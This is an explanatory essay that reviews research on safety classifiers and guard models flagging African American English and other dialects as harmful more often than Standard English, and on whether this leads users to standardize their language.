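# Whether safety classifiers push users toward standardized language, and what follows

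## The question and the chain of causes it assumes

Safety classifiers are programs that score a text for harm and flag it when the score passes a threshold. AI companies run them on users' messages to chatbots and on the chatbots' replies, and social media companies run them on posts. Some flag harmless text more often when it is in a stigmatized dialect, a rule-governed variety of a language that schools, employers or other institutions commonly treat as incorrect. The best-documented case is African American English (AAE), which many African Americans speak. If AAE speakers know or suspect that a program is assessing their words, they may shift toward standard English. That could change how much help they get from AI models and make the text that future models learn from less varied.

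In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) sent chatbots the same everyday requests in several varieties of English. In one of the African American English (AAE) requests, the user buys theater tickets for a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", adds that "My boss says the budget been canceled this month", and asks, "Do y'all have any tips?" The version in Standard English, the variety that institutions treat as correct, differs only in using *keeps*, *has been* and *you*.

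Both versions are harmless, but a person who would naturally write the AAE version might send the other one for several reasons. The user may worry that a filter will mistake the dialect for something offensive, or only that the chatbot will misread it. Or the user may have no worry at all, and may have learned at school to write to strangers that way or slipped into the style of the chatbot, which answers in Standard English by default. The message is the same in every case, but only the fear of a filter involves safety classifiers, and this is most of why the question is hard to answer.

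### What a classifier takes in and puts out

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide for developers describes a typical service. It takes in text or an image and returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of thirteen categories (harassment, hate, self-harm and so on), and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The score is the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category, so a 0.9 for harassment doesn't mean that the harassment is severe. The model learned to produce these scores from examples, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists de-identified real-world data, expert labels and synthetic text among the sources of those examples.

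A guard model does the same job using a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or a reply breaks a safety policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes how the outputs vary. Google's ShieldGemma takes the text and a written policy and returns the probability that the text violates the policy. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns "safe" or "unsafe", with a category from a list of fourteen hazards. AllenAI's WildGuard outputs yes or no for whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

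A score has no consequences until somebody picks a threshold. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran a description of an unmade bed with an open laptop on it through NSFW-T, a small open-source text filter that they tested as a safeguard for image generators. In Standard English the description scored 0.07. In AAE ("Black an' white photo, unmade bed all messed up") it scored 0.69. The filter's threshold is 0.5, so the Standard English description passed and the AAE one did not. A threshold of 0.7 would have let both through, and a threshold of 0.05 would have stopped both. (The pair isn't perfect. A language model did the translating, and "all messed up" adds a little to "unmade". Still, both describe a harmless picture of a bedroom.)

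Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, illustrates this point with a teaching tool whose slider changes a classifier's verdicts but not its scores. The threshold is a policy that a person sets, and companies do change it. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg announcing that Meta would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence before taking down content". People whose content is classified usually can't see the threshold. As Chance and Chang point out, OpenAI publishes its categories but not its decision boundary. In OpenAI's sample output, a frame from a war movie scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it for violence but not for graphic violence. A reader can infer only that the threshold for violence is below 0.86 and the threshold for graphic violence is above 0.38.

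Two rates describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. The true positive rate is the share of harmful texts that it correctly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either, so a company that lowers it to catch more harmful texts will generally flag more harmless ones too.

Kim and colleagues put 2,400 harmless picture captions through NSFW-T, which flagged 15.58% of them in Standard English and 32.37% in AAE. The flagging gap is the difference in false positive rate between a dialect and Standard English when the content is the same, here 16.79 percentage points. OpenAI's moderation service had no such gap. It flagged about 0.2% of the harmless captions in Standard English and about 0.1% in AAE. But it caught only 30% of the prompts that the benchmark counted as harmful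 in Standard English, and 27% in AAE.

So a low false positive rate isn't enough to make a classifier good. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderators, reports the same pattern in guard models. All four it covers raised fewer false alarms than the average for general-purpose language models, yet Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) warn in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that making a system less sensitive to spare a dialect's speakers from false flags also weakens their protection from abuse.

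Neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate gives the share of flags that are wrong, though people often confuse that share with the false positive rate. Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, and that a classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong, although 99% of harmless messages pass. Real figures can be similar. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students judged 500 web sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what three guard models flagged. That figure doesn't estimate everyday error, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

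### Where classifiers act

Filtering starts with the training text, before the model exists. Developers remove web content they don't want a model to learn from. Stranisci and colleagues audited four such filters, two word lists and two trained classifiers. A person whose forum post is removed at this stage is not told.

Once a chatbot is running, a classifier can check both the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply. OpenAI lets developers request scores for both along with the generated text. The chatbot still writes its answer, and the developer decides whether to show it. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than as an automatic block. Even a sensible refusal, meaning a chatbot's decision not to answer, can trigger a flag on the reply because it discusses the harmful subject. Refusals can come from the model itself or from a separate classifier, and the two may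 look the same to the user. Any gap in how often classifiers flag dialect and standardized language should also matter more for prompts than for replies, since chatbots rarely write in dialect unless someone asks them to.

Social media platforms use classifiers to moderate posts. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers, according to the company's *How enforcement technology works*. Most removals on Facebook and Instagram happen automatically, often before anyone has seen the post, according to Meta's 2023 page *How technology detects violations*. A demotion is much easier for a post's author to miss than a deletion, because the post stays up but reaches fewer people.

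The technology in these places is becoming more similar. Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that many platforms relied on, is being phased out, and Chance and Chang describe platforms replacing it with large language models.

### A dialect has a grammar

A classifier that treats AAE as damaged Standard English gets the language wrong. The Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), called AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The resolution followed a national row over a Californian school board's plan to take the dialect into account in teaching.

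The verb *be* illustrates the linguists' point. In AAE, "He runnin" means that he is running now, while "He be runnin", which linguists call habitual *be*, means that he usually is. Rickford, in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, notes that Standard English can draw this distinction only by adding an adverb such as *usually*. Children master habitual *be* early. Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* describes a 1998 study in which Janice Jackson showed five- and six-year-olds a picture of Elmo eating cookies and another of Cookie Monster ill in bed with no cookies. When asked "Who be eating cookies?", the AAE speakers pointed to Cookie Monster, while the children who spoke only Standard English pointed to Elmo. The AAE speakers chose Elmo when asked who *is* eating cookies.

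"He runnin" also lacks *is*. Linguists call this the absent copula, or missing linking verb, although the missing word here is strictly an auxiliary. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE reports that speakers almost always keep *I'm* and *it's*, so they wouldn't normally say "I at the library", although "She at the library" is ordinary AAE. The ticket buyer's request follows rules too. "The budget been canceled" is *has been* without the *has*, and "who keep dragging me" has the bare verb that AAE generally uses with every subject, but "My boss says" has the standard ending. This mixture is normal. Rickford observes that probably nobody uses every feature of the dialect all the time.

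Rickford also notes that AAE features are more common in informal talk than in formal settings or in writing, so a chatbot user who types Standard English may be doing what people do whenever they write. A count of AAE features in chatbot prompts therefore can't show that users are moving away from dialect without a baseline to compare it with.

Sociolinguists have terms for such adjustments, which Kou and colleagues take from the psychologist Howard Giles. Accommodation is adjusting one's language to a listener. Convergence is moving toward the listener's variety, divergence is moving away from it to stress the difference, and maintenance is keeping one's own. A standardizing shift is a move from a stigmatized dialect toward the standard variety in a given setting. When a chatbot answers in Standard English, convergence and a standardizing shift look identical, even if no classifier is running.

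### Five claims

The worry that classifiers push people toward standard language combines several claims, and each can be true while the next is false.

1. *Classifiers flag dialect more than Standard English when the content is the same.* There is good evidence of this for AAE and some classifiers. But much of the flagging happens out of sight, so users may have no idea.
2. *Users know or suspect it.* They may still carry on as before, out of pride, out of habit, or because a flag costs them little.
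3. *They shift toward Standard English.* The chatbot may understand both versions equally well and give the same answer to each.
4. *The shift changes the help they get.* The change could go either way: fewer refusals and misreadings, or advice that fits the person less well because the request has lost some of its meaning. (A writer who swaps habitual *be* for *is* has changed the claim.) Even a large effect on help might leave no mark on training data, if developers never train on those conversations.
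5. *The shift changes the data.* For this to matter, the people who shift must make up a noticeable part of the dialect text that a developer would otherwise have collected and kept.

The claims about help and about data both depend on the shift toward standardized language, but not on each other. Users can also suspect a flagging gap where none exists. People who have heard that AI systems penalize AAE might change how they write to a service that treats both varieties alike, and might keep doing so long after a company has fixed its classifier. A badly biased filter can also be so hard to notice that nobody adapts to it.

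No known experiment tests the whole chain, from a biased classifier through a user's suspicion to a changed answer or dataset. The evidence covers individual links and comes mostly from studies done for other purposes.

### Avoiding a penalty and being understood

The link from suspicion to shift is the easiest one to get wrong, because people switch out of their dialect for two different reasons. They may want to be understood, or they may want to avoid a penalty because they expect the listener to understand them but think less of them or punish them.

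For *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities*, Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 AAE speakers in 2021, mostly about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Many described switching to a more standard variety because the technology kept getting their words wrong. "You have to alter your voice to make it more white sounding," one said. The paper also cites work on AAE speakers who switch to avoid discrimination in places such as schools and workplaces, where the listener has usually understood every word. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people adapt their speech to make machines work, but rather weak evidence that they fear a safety filter.

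The remedy depends on why people shift. If they want to avoid a penalty, closing the flagging gap should help, provided they find out about it. If they want to be understood, even a perfectly fair classifier won't help, and the chatbot has to get better at AAE. The motive should also affect when people shift and what they change. Someone avoiding a filter has reason to start before anything goes wrong and to drop the words that look riskiest, such as profanity or a reclaimed slur (a slur that members of the targeted group use without hostility), while leaving harmless grammar alone. Someone trying to be understood has reason to wait for a misunderstanding and then fix whatever seems to have caused it.

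Refusals make the two motives hard to tell apart. A user whose harmless question is refused may conclude that the chatbot misread it or that the chatbot disapproved of how it sounded. The user will probably rephrase it in either case, and chat logs would show the same rewrite. To separate the motives, a researcher would have to ask users, or tell some that a filter is checking their messages and others that the system has trouble with dialect, and then compare what they write.

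## Why classifiers mistake dialect for harm

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API gave the standard sentence a toxicity score of 6% and the AAE one 95%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, while an AAE greeting with the same meaning scored 90%. That greeting contains the n-word in its *-a* spelling, a reclaimed slur.

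Perspective learned its scores from crowdworkers' toxicity ratings, not from a rule engineers wrote against African American English (AAE). The crowdworkers rated comments without knowing who wrote them. What triggers the flags affects how users can avoid them, because dropping risky words works only if AAE grammar doesn't trigger flags too.

### From keyword search to flag

The error can start when researchers collect data, before anyone labels it. Abuse is a small share of what people post, so researchers usually find examples by searching for suspicious words. For a dataset published in 2017, Thomas Davidson and coauthors collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced dictionary of hate speech, and paid crowdworkers to sort 24,783 of them into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Two of the coauthors later audited this dataset and four others. In *Racial Bias in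 Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) note that the 2017 dataset over-represents African American English (AAE) because AAE speakers use some of the search terms that turned up most often on Twitter. Since the crowdworkers labeled 77% of the tweets offensive, the dataset contains a lot of AAE but little that is labeled harmless.

Sap and colleagues compared tweets' labels with their dialect, which they estimated using a detector that Blodgett and coauthors built in 2016. The detector was trained to link words to racial groups using about 60 million tweets and census data on race for the places they were sent from. Most of the Twitter studies below rely on it, and it recognizes AAE largely by vocabulary, a problem discussed later. The more AAE-like a tweet's words were, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive". The correlation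 was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a second dataset, about 100,000 tweets that Founta and coauthors published in 2018, the correlation between AAE and the label "abusive" was about 0.35.

Training builds that correlation into the classifier's scores. The simplest kind of classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a tweet and converts the sum into a probability that the tweet would be labeled "offensive". Training sets the weights to reproduce the labels as closely as possible, so a word that appears mostly in "offensive" tweets gets a high weight even if it is harmless. Suppose that one training tweet in ten is labeled "offensive", and that each of three harmless AAE spellings is three times as common in those tweets as in the rest. If the classifier treats the spellings as independent clues, each one triples the odds. A tweet with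 one of them scores 25%, a tweet with two scores 50%, and a tweet with all three scores 75%.

Correcting the labels might not remove the bias. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model can learn a spurious link between African American English (AAE) and abuse even from perfect annotations. This would happen, for example, if the training data came from a keyword search that returned mostly abusive examples of AAE.

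Finally, a threshold turns the score into a flag, and the threshold is the same for everyone. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the two datasets and tested it on tweets that the crowdworkers had considered inoffensive. The classifier trained on the 2017 data labeled 46.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the tweets that the detector classed as white-aligned English. The one trained on the 2018 data wrongly labeled 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. The true error rates for AAE may well be higher, because if the workers mislabeled a harmless AAE tweet and the classifier then flagged it, the flag was counted as correct.

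Accuracy alone would not have revealed this. The first classifier labeled 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly, but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. A classifier could score well on the AAE tweets by flagging nearly all of them, because so many were labeled offensive.

Moving the threshold doesn't help much either. Ghimire ran 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 Standard English tweets through toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. At every threshold except the extremes, it flagged more of the AAE tweets.

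### What the annotators knew and believed

Crowdworkers usually see a tweet without its author, its audience or the conversation around it. To find out whether context would change their labels, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the tweets. The second also saw the dialect the detector had assigned to each tweet, and the third saw each tweet with its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect.

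Without context, workers rated AAE tweets as potentially offensive to somebody 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% when they saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they saw the author's likely race. Workers said they were personally offended 26.9% of the time without context, 23.2% with the dialect and 18.0% with the race. For personal offense, only the race information made a statistically significant difference.

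People often cite this experiment as evidence that annotators mislabel AAE because they don't recognize it. I think that reading is a little too strong, because besides a dialect or a race, the second and third groups were also told that the *-a* form of the n-word and the suffix *-ass* are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Some workers may have just applied that rule. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. This hardly matters to somebody building a dataset, because an instruction that is easy to add and improves the labels is worth having however it works.

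Prejudice is another candidate. In *Annotators with Attitudes*,

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own attitudes. Five of the posts were in African American English (AAE) and contained no swearing. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. How offensive people found the AAE posts didn't vary significantly with their scores on the scale or between Black and white annotators. The scale correlated much more strongly with ratings of anti-Black posts, which people with higher scores found much less offensive (a correlation of -0.513).

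A second study in the same paper used 173 annotators and 571 posts, and its AAE posts could contain swearing. Conservative annotators rated these posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist, and the difference was larger for posts containing the reclaimed n-word. Annotators' attitudes therefore seem to affect the labels, mostly through particular words, but the effect is too small to explain a false positive rate five times as high.

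Choosing better annotators has also had mixed results. One of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues audited had labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, but the classifier trained on it still flagged AAE-like tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. Replacing people with language models may not help either. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that the models' labels reflect racial stereotypes.

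### Is it only the swearing?

Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then repeatedly drew random samples from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language the detector strongly associated with Black Americans, and from 14.5 million by users whose language it associated with white Americans. In almost every comparison, the classifiers labeled tweets from the first group as harmful more often.

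There is an obvious objection, which the researchers saw coming. The first group's tweets might just contain more profanity, and the classifiers might flag the same words in anybody's tweets. The *-a* form of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and "b*tch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. So they ran the comparison again using only tweets that contained one of those words. The table shows how many times as often each classifier gave a label to Black-aligned tweets as to white-aligned ones. (It leaves out the labels for spam and racism. The racism labels were very rare in both groups.)

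| Training data | Label | All tweets | Tweets with the n-word (*-a*) | Tweets with "b*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson and coauthors, 2017 | Hate speech | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson and coauthors, 2017 | Offensive | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck and coauthors, 2017 | Harassment | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
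| Founta and coauthors, 2018 | Hate speech | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta and coauthors, 2018 | Abusive | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the ratios shrink toward 1, but this gives the objection little support. The classifiers trained on the 2017 Davidson data and the 2018 Founta data gave a harmful label to more than 98% of the tweets containing either word, whoever wrote them, so the rates could barely differ between groups of authors. The 2.7 in the last column concerns only which harmful label a tweet received.

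The classifier trained on the 2017 data gave a harmful label to about 22% of Black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones, a gap of roughly 14 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either of the two words, they would account for only about 3 of those points. Other swear words and differences in subject could account for more. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) found that some topics in the 2018 Founta data were both disproportionately associated with AAE and disproportionately labeled abusive.

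Sap and colleagues removed all tweets containing a given word, recalculated the correlation between AAE and the labels, and repeated this for every word in the vocabulary. Almost all the correlations persisted. The exception was the "hateful" label in the 2018 data, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.141 to 0.047 after they removed tweets containing the *-a* form of the n-word. So no single word explains all the correlations, but profanity as a whole still might, because each test left in tweets with other swear words.

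In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of swear words directly. They trained two classifiers, one on the 2017 data and one on the 2018 data, and collected about 6,000 AAE tweets with swear words. They then replaced each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning, so that "Brittany dry ass" became "Brittany dry butt". The share of tweets that the first classifier called offensive fell from 96.18% to 64.07%, and the share that the second called hate speech fell from 27.89% to 5.50%.

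Those are large drops, but the classifiers still gave some harmful label to 66% and 57% of the cleaned-up tweets. Part of the remainder comes from imperfect cleaning. In a hand check of 50 tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Even if every failed replacement kept its flag, though, around half of the successful ones would still have one. (Some tweets may also have been hostile, and "butt" isn't exactly formal.)

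In the same paper, Harris and colleagues tested grammar and found almost no effect. The first classifier labeled 28.46% of all 50,000 AAE tweets offensive, compared with 28.30% of those with AAE auxiliary verbs such as *finna* ("about to") and 27.91% of those with markers such as habitual *be*. This is decent evidence that such features don't raise the rate much within AAE. But every tweet in the sample was already very likely to be AAE, so the comparison can't show what would happen if the writer had used standard grammar instead. They recommend testing that in future work. They also had no Standard English tweets to clean up in the same way, so they can't tell how much of the gap between dialects comes from swearing.

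Profanity also looks important in Ghimire's results. The AAE tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for Standard English. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must be raising the average. The largest relative difference was for "identity hate", where AAE scored 8.8 times as high, and reclaimed slurs would be a natural explanation. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and didn't control for profanity, so we can't tell from this benchmark whether profanity explains the gap.

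*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on tweets, YouTube text and two sets of spoken interviews. After controlling for parts of speech, word categories and overall meaning, it found that most of the tools were biased against African American English in most settings.

Even if profanity explained the whole gap, the classifiers would still be making mistakes. Sabadin and colleagues point to results from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. The four models in the original HateCheck study classified harmless profanity almost perfectly, but they got only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs right. The models could evidently learn that "That's a great fucking idea" is fine, but they had not learned the same about words that particular communities use affectionately.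 A speaker can avoid being flagged for such a word without giving up AAE grammar, but still has to give up part of the dialect.

### The same pictures in six varieties

Comparing different people's tweets always leaves some doubt about what differs besides dialect. A cleaner method is to write the same content in two varieties. The largest test of safety filters to do this is the audit by Kim and colleagues, which started with 4,616 Standard English prompts for image generators, 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful. GPT-5.4 translated each one into five dialects, giving 23,080 dialect prompts. The harmless prompts came from ordinary photo captions about things like food, animals and trains, which removes most of the concern about subject matter.

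The researchers tested three text filters. NSFW-T is the small open classifier that flagged the unmade bed. LatentGuard, also open, measures how close a prompt is to a list of harmful concepts. The third filter is OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives their false positive rates.

| Variety | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 15.58% | 3.79% | 0.21% |
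| AAE | 32.37% | 8.08% | 0.09% |
| Chicano English | 43.75% | 2.83% | 0.21% |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.29% | 8.62% | 0.25% |
| Indian English | 15.70% | 1.29% | 0.17% |
| Jamaican English | 8.04% | 6.46% | 0.17% |

These results show no general penalty for dialect. NSFW-T was hardest on Chicano English, a variety with Spanish influence, and easier on Jamaican English than on Standard English. LatentGuard's false positive rate was more than twice as high for AAE as for Standard English, but slightly lower for Chicano English. OpenAI's service flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed harmful prompts somewhat more often in four of the five dialects.

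NSFW-T also flagged more of the harmful prompts in AAE, about 88% compared with 72% in Standard English. So AAE seems to raise its scores whether or not the prompt is harmful, which has much the same effect as setting a lower threshold for AAE speakers.

To test whether the filter was just reacting to unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the Standard English prompts. They measured unfamiliarity as distance from the original prompt, using CLIP, a model that represents texts as lists of numbers and gives similar texts similar numbers. For each prompt, a program adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled version was as far from the original as the dialect version was. If unfamiliarity alone caused the flags, the typos should have caused about as many as the dialect did.

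Typos matched to AAE changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by 0.03 percentage points, while AAE raised it by 16.79. A prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in Standard English and 0.04 with typos. The AAE version, in which the boy was "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", scored 0.92. The Jamaican results also suggest that distance from Standard English doesn't explain the false positives. By CLIP's measure, the harmless Jamaican prompts were slightly further from Standard English than the AAE ones, yet NSFW-T flagged about a quarter as many of them.

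For LatentGuard, by contrast, the typos used as a control raised the false positive rate by 3.09 points, compared with 4.29 for AAE. Most of its extra false positives on AAE therefore seem to be a reaction to unfamiliar text. One weakness of the control is that text equally unfamiliar to CLIP may not be equally unfamiliar to NSFW-T, which is a different model.

Machine translation could have skewed the experiment by making the prompts more harmful. To check for this, the researchers had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the dialect prompts back into Standard English, and compared the results with the originals. OpenAI's service classified both prompts the same way in 98.9% of the pairs. A language model that rated harmfulness on a five-point scale gave both prompts the same rating in 94.86% of pairs, and another rated the content as the same in 98.46%.

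That is good evidence that the translations kept the prompts' meaning, but weaker evidence that they kept the tone, because translating back into Standard English can remove slang that the first translation added. In one harmful prompt, "exhausted" became "tired as hell" in AAE. The Chicano English version of a caption about a train describes the lights as "all glowing and stuff", and NSFW-T scored it 0.93, against 0.15 for the original. No native speakers checked the prompts, and the paper gives no count of swear words.

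The paired design deals with the objection that AAE speakers tweet about different things, and it makes heavy profanity an unlikely explanation for flags on captions about pizza and trains. But it can't separate dialect from informality. Adding a version in casual Standard English, with "and stuff" and dropped *g*'s but no dialect grammar, would help a lot. Without one, it's unclear whether an AAE speaker could avoid being flagged by NSFW-T by writing more formally in AAE.

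Kim and colleagues also examined the images generated from the prompts. Without safeguards, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced about equally safe images for every variety. But PromptGuard, which attaches a learned safety instruction to each prompt, appeared to distort harmless images for about 20% of Standard English prompts, 44% of AAE prompts and 40% of Indian English prompts, so at least one safeguard did worse on Indian English too. The measure is rough because it counts any image that drifted from the request, whatever the reason. Safe Latent Diffusion, a safeguard that works on the image as it forms, had almost no such gap. PromptGuard users whose images were distorted would see no sign that a safety system was involved.

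### Teaching a classifier that dialect can be harmless

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce dialect bias since the first audits. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* used adversarial training, which trains a model so that a second model can't recover certain information from it, in this case dialect. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) added a specialized classifier for AAE and report substantially less bias with little loss of performance. According to Harris and colleagues, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) showed that common debiasing techniques work less well than fixing the training data.

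Kim and colleagues' results support changing the training data. They used their own prompts to retrain the type of model behind NSFW-T, varying the share of dialect prompts while keeping the total number the same. When the training data contained only Standard English, the false positive rates for the five dialects differed from the Standard English rate by an average of 11.47 percentage points. Accuracy was 95% overall but 68% for the worst-served group. The gap disappeared when the training data contained equal shares of all six varieties.

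A small share of dialect prompts in the training data was enough to nearly close the gap. The average gap was 5.24 points when dialect prompts made up 0.5% of the data, and 0.12 points at 1%. The training set had roughly 4,150 prompts, so 1% is about 40 prompts across all five dialects. The researchers describe fully balanced data as practically infeasible for marginalized dialects, but their table suggests that a developer might need far less dialect data than that.

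Where even that is too much, another option is to show the model its few dialect examples more often. When dialect made up 0.5% of the training data, this cut the gap from 5.24 points to 3.00. Also concentrating training on whichever group the model handles worst brought the gap to 2.93, so nearly all of the benefit came from the repetition. Because results varied widely between training runs, small differences don't mean much.

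Real classifiers will probably be harder to fix. The retrained models got close to 100% of the test prompts right, which suggests the test was easy. The harmless and harmful prompts came from different collections, so a model could partly succeed by telling the collections apart, and the same translator wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. The experiment also shows that a lack of dialect in the training data *can* produce a flagging gap, but not that it did so in NSFW-T.

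Adding AAE to the training data could backfire if the labels still link it to harm. Davidson's 2017 dataset had, if anything, too much AAE, and it produced the largest disparities of the five. AAE was a good predictor of the label "offensive" in that dataset, and more tweets collected and labeled in the same way would have strengthened the association. In Kim and colleagues' balanced data, each dialect appears in harmless prompts about as often as Standard English does, so dialect doesn't help the model predict harm.

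## What current guard models and chatbots do with dialect

The best-known findings on dialect bias come from tweets of the 2010s and from classifiers that researchers trained on them. Companies now rely on guard models and general-purpose language models, which are trained on far more text and can often take a written policy into account. Some of these handle dialect better, as OpenAI's moderation service did on Kim and colleagues' harmless captions. But in an audit from November 2026, another system wrongly flagged every reclaimed slur in the sample, and several recent systems miss more harm when the text isn't in the standard form of the language.

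### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API, a free service that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, says "we are setting our sights on new challenges". *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service.

Old tests of Perspective were unreliable guides to its behavior well before the shutdown, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of the changes. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. A score from 2019 may therefore not have held for long. Outsiders couldn't explain the bias because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were. From January nobody will be able to rerun the tests,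 although Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text.

The possible replacements for Perspective have some of the same problems. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data that Jigsaw released, scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", according to its documentation. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the name, so an audit of the service can go out of date, as audits of Perspective did.

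ShieldGemma is more flexible because its operator supplies the policy. An operator who wants to allow reclaimed slurs could in principle write that into the policy.

### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested whether that works, using 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post's use of the slur as reclaimed or derogatory, after being told to assume that the author belonged to the group. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

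The researchers ran the posts through OpenAI's moderation service, three guard models (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Most of these systems date from around 2024.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of the three slurs and nearly every derogatory one, so on these posts it worked much like a keyword search. Its labels were right 37% of the time, while labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better than that, and only when the prompt included definitions.

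The systems did worst on the n-word. The researchers measured agreement with the community's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from -0.10 to 0.30 depending on the system. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. Agreement was highest for the b-word, possibly because people of all backgrounds use it in a friendly way, so the models have seen plenty of harmless examples, but the audit can't establish the cause.

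Some systems also scored some acceptable uses too high and some derogatory uses too low. OpenAI's service gave many reclaimed uses raised scores for hate or harassment, but gave many derogatory uses of the b-word a hate score near zero.

Adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt brought four systems closer to the community's labels and made two others worse. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard don't take such instructions in this setup. ShieldGemma improved after the researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. On average, the probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost the same, 0.15 and 0.13. The statement therefore had much the same effect as raising the threshold. Because ShieldGemma's threshold was 0.5, a drop of 0.13 clears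 only posts that scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and it lets some hateful posts through as well.

The audit probably makes the systems look somewhat worse than they are. The annotators knew to assume that the author was a member of the group, but the basic prompt left that assumption out. The prompt with definitions included it, so some of the improvement may come from the assumption rather than the definitions. AllenAI also built WildGuard to judge requests to chatbots, not tweets. The results for OpenAI's service are hard to interpret because the paper reports written explanations from it, although OpenAI's own guide describes a service that returns only flags and scores.

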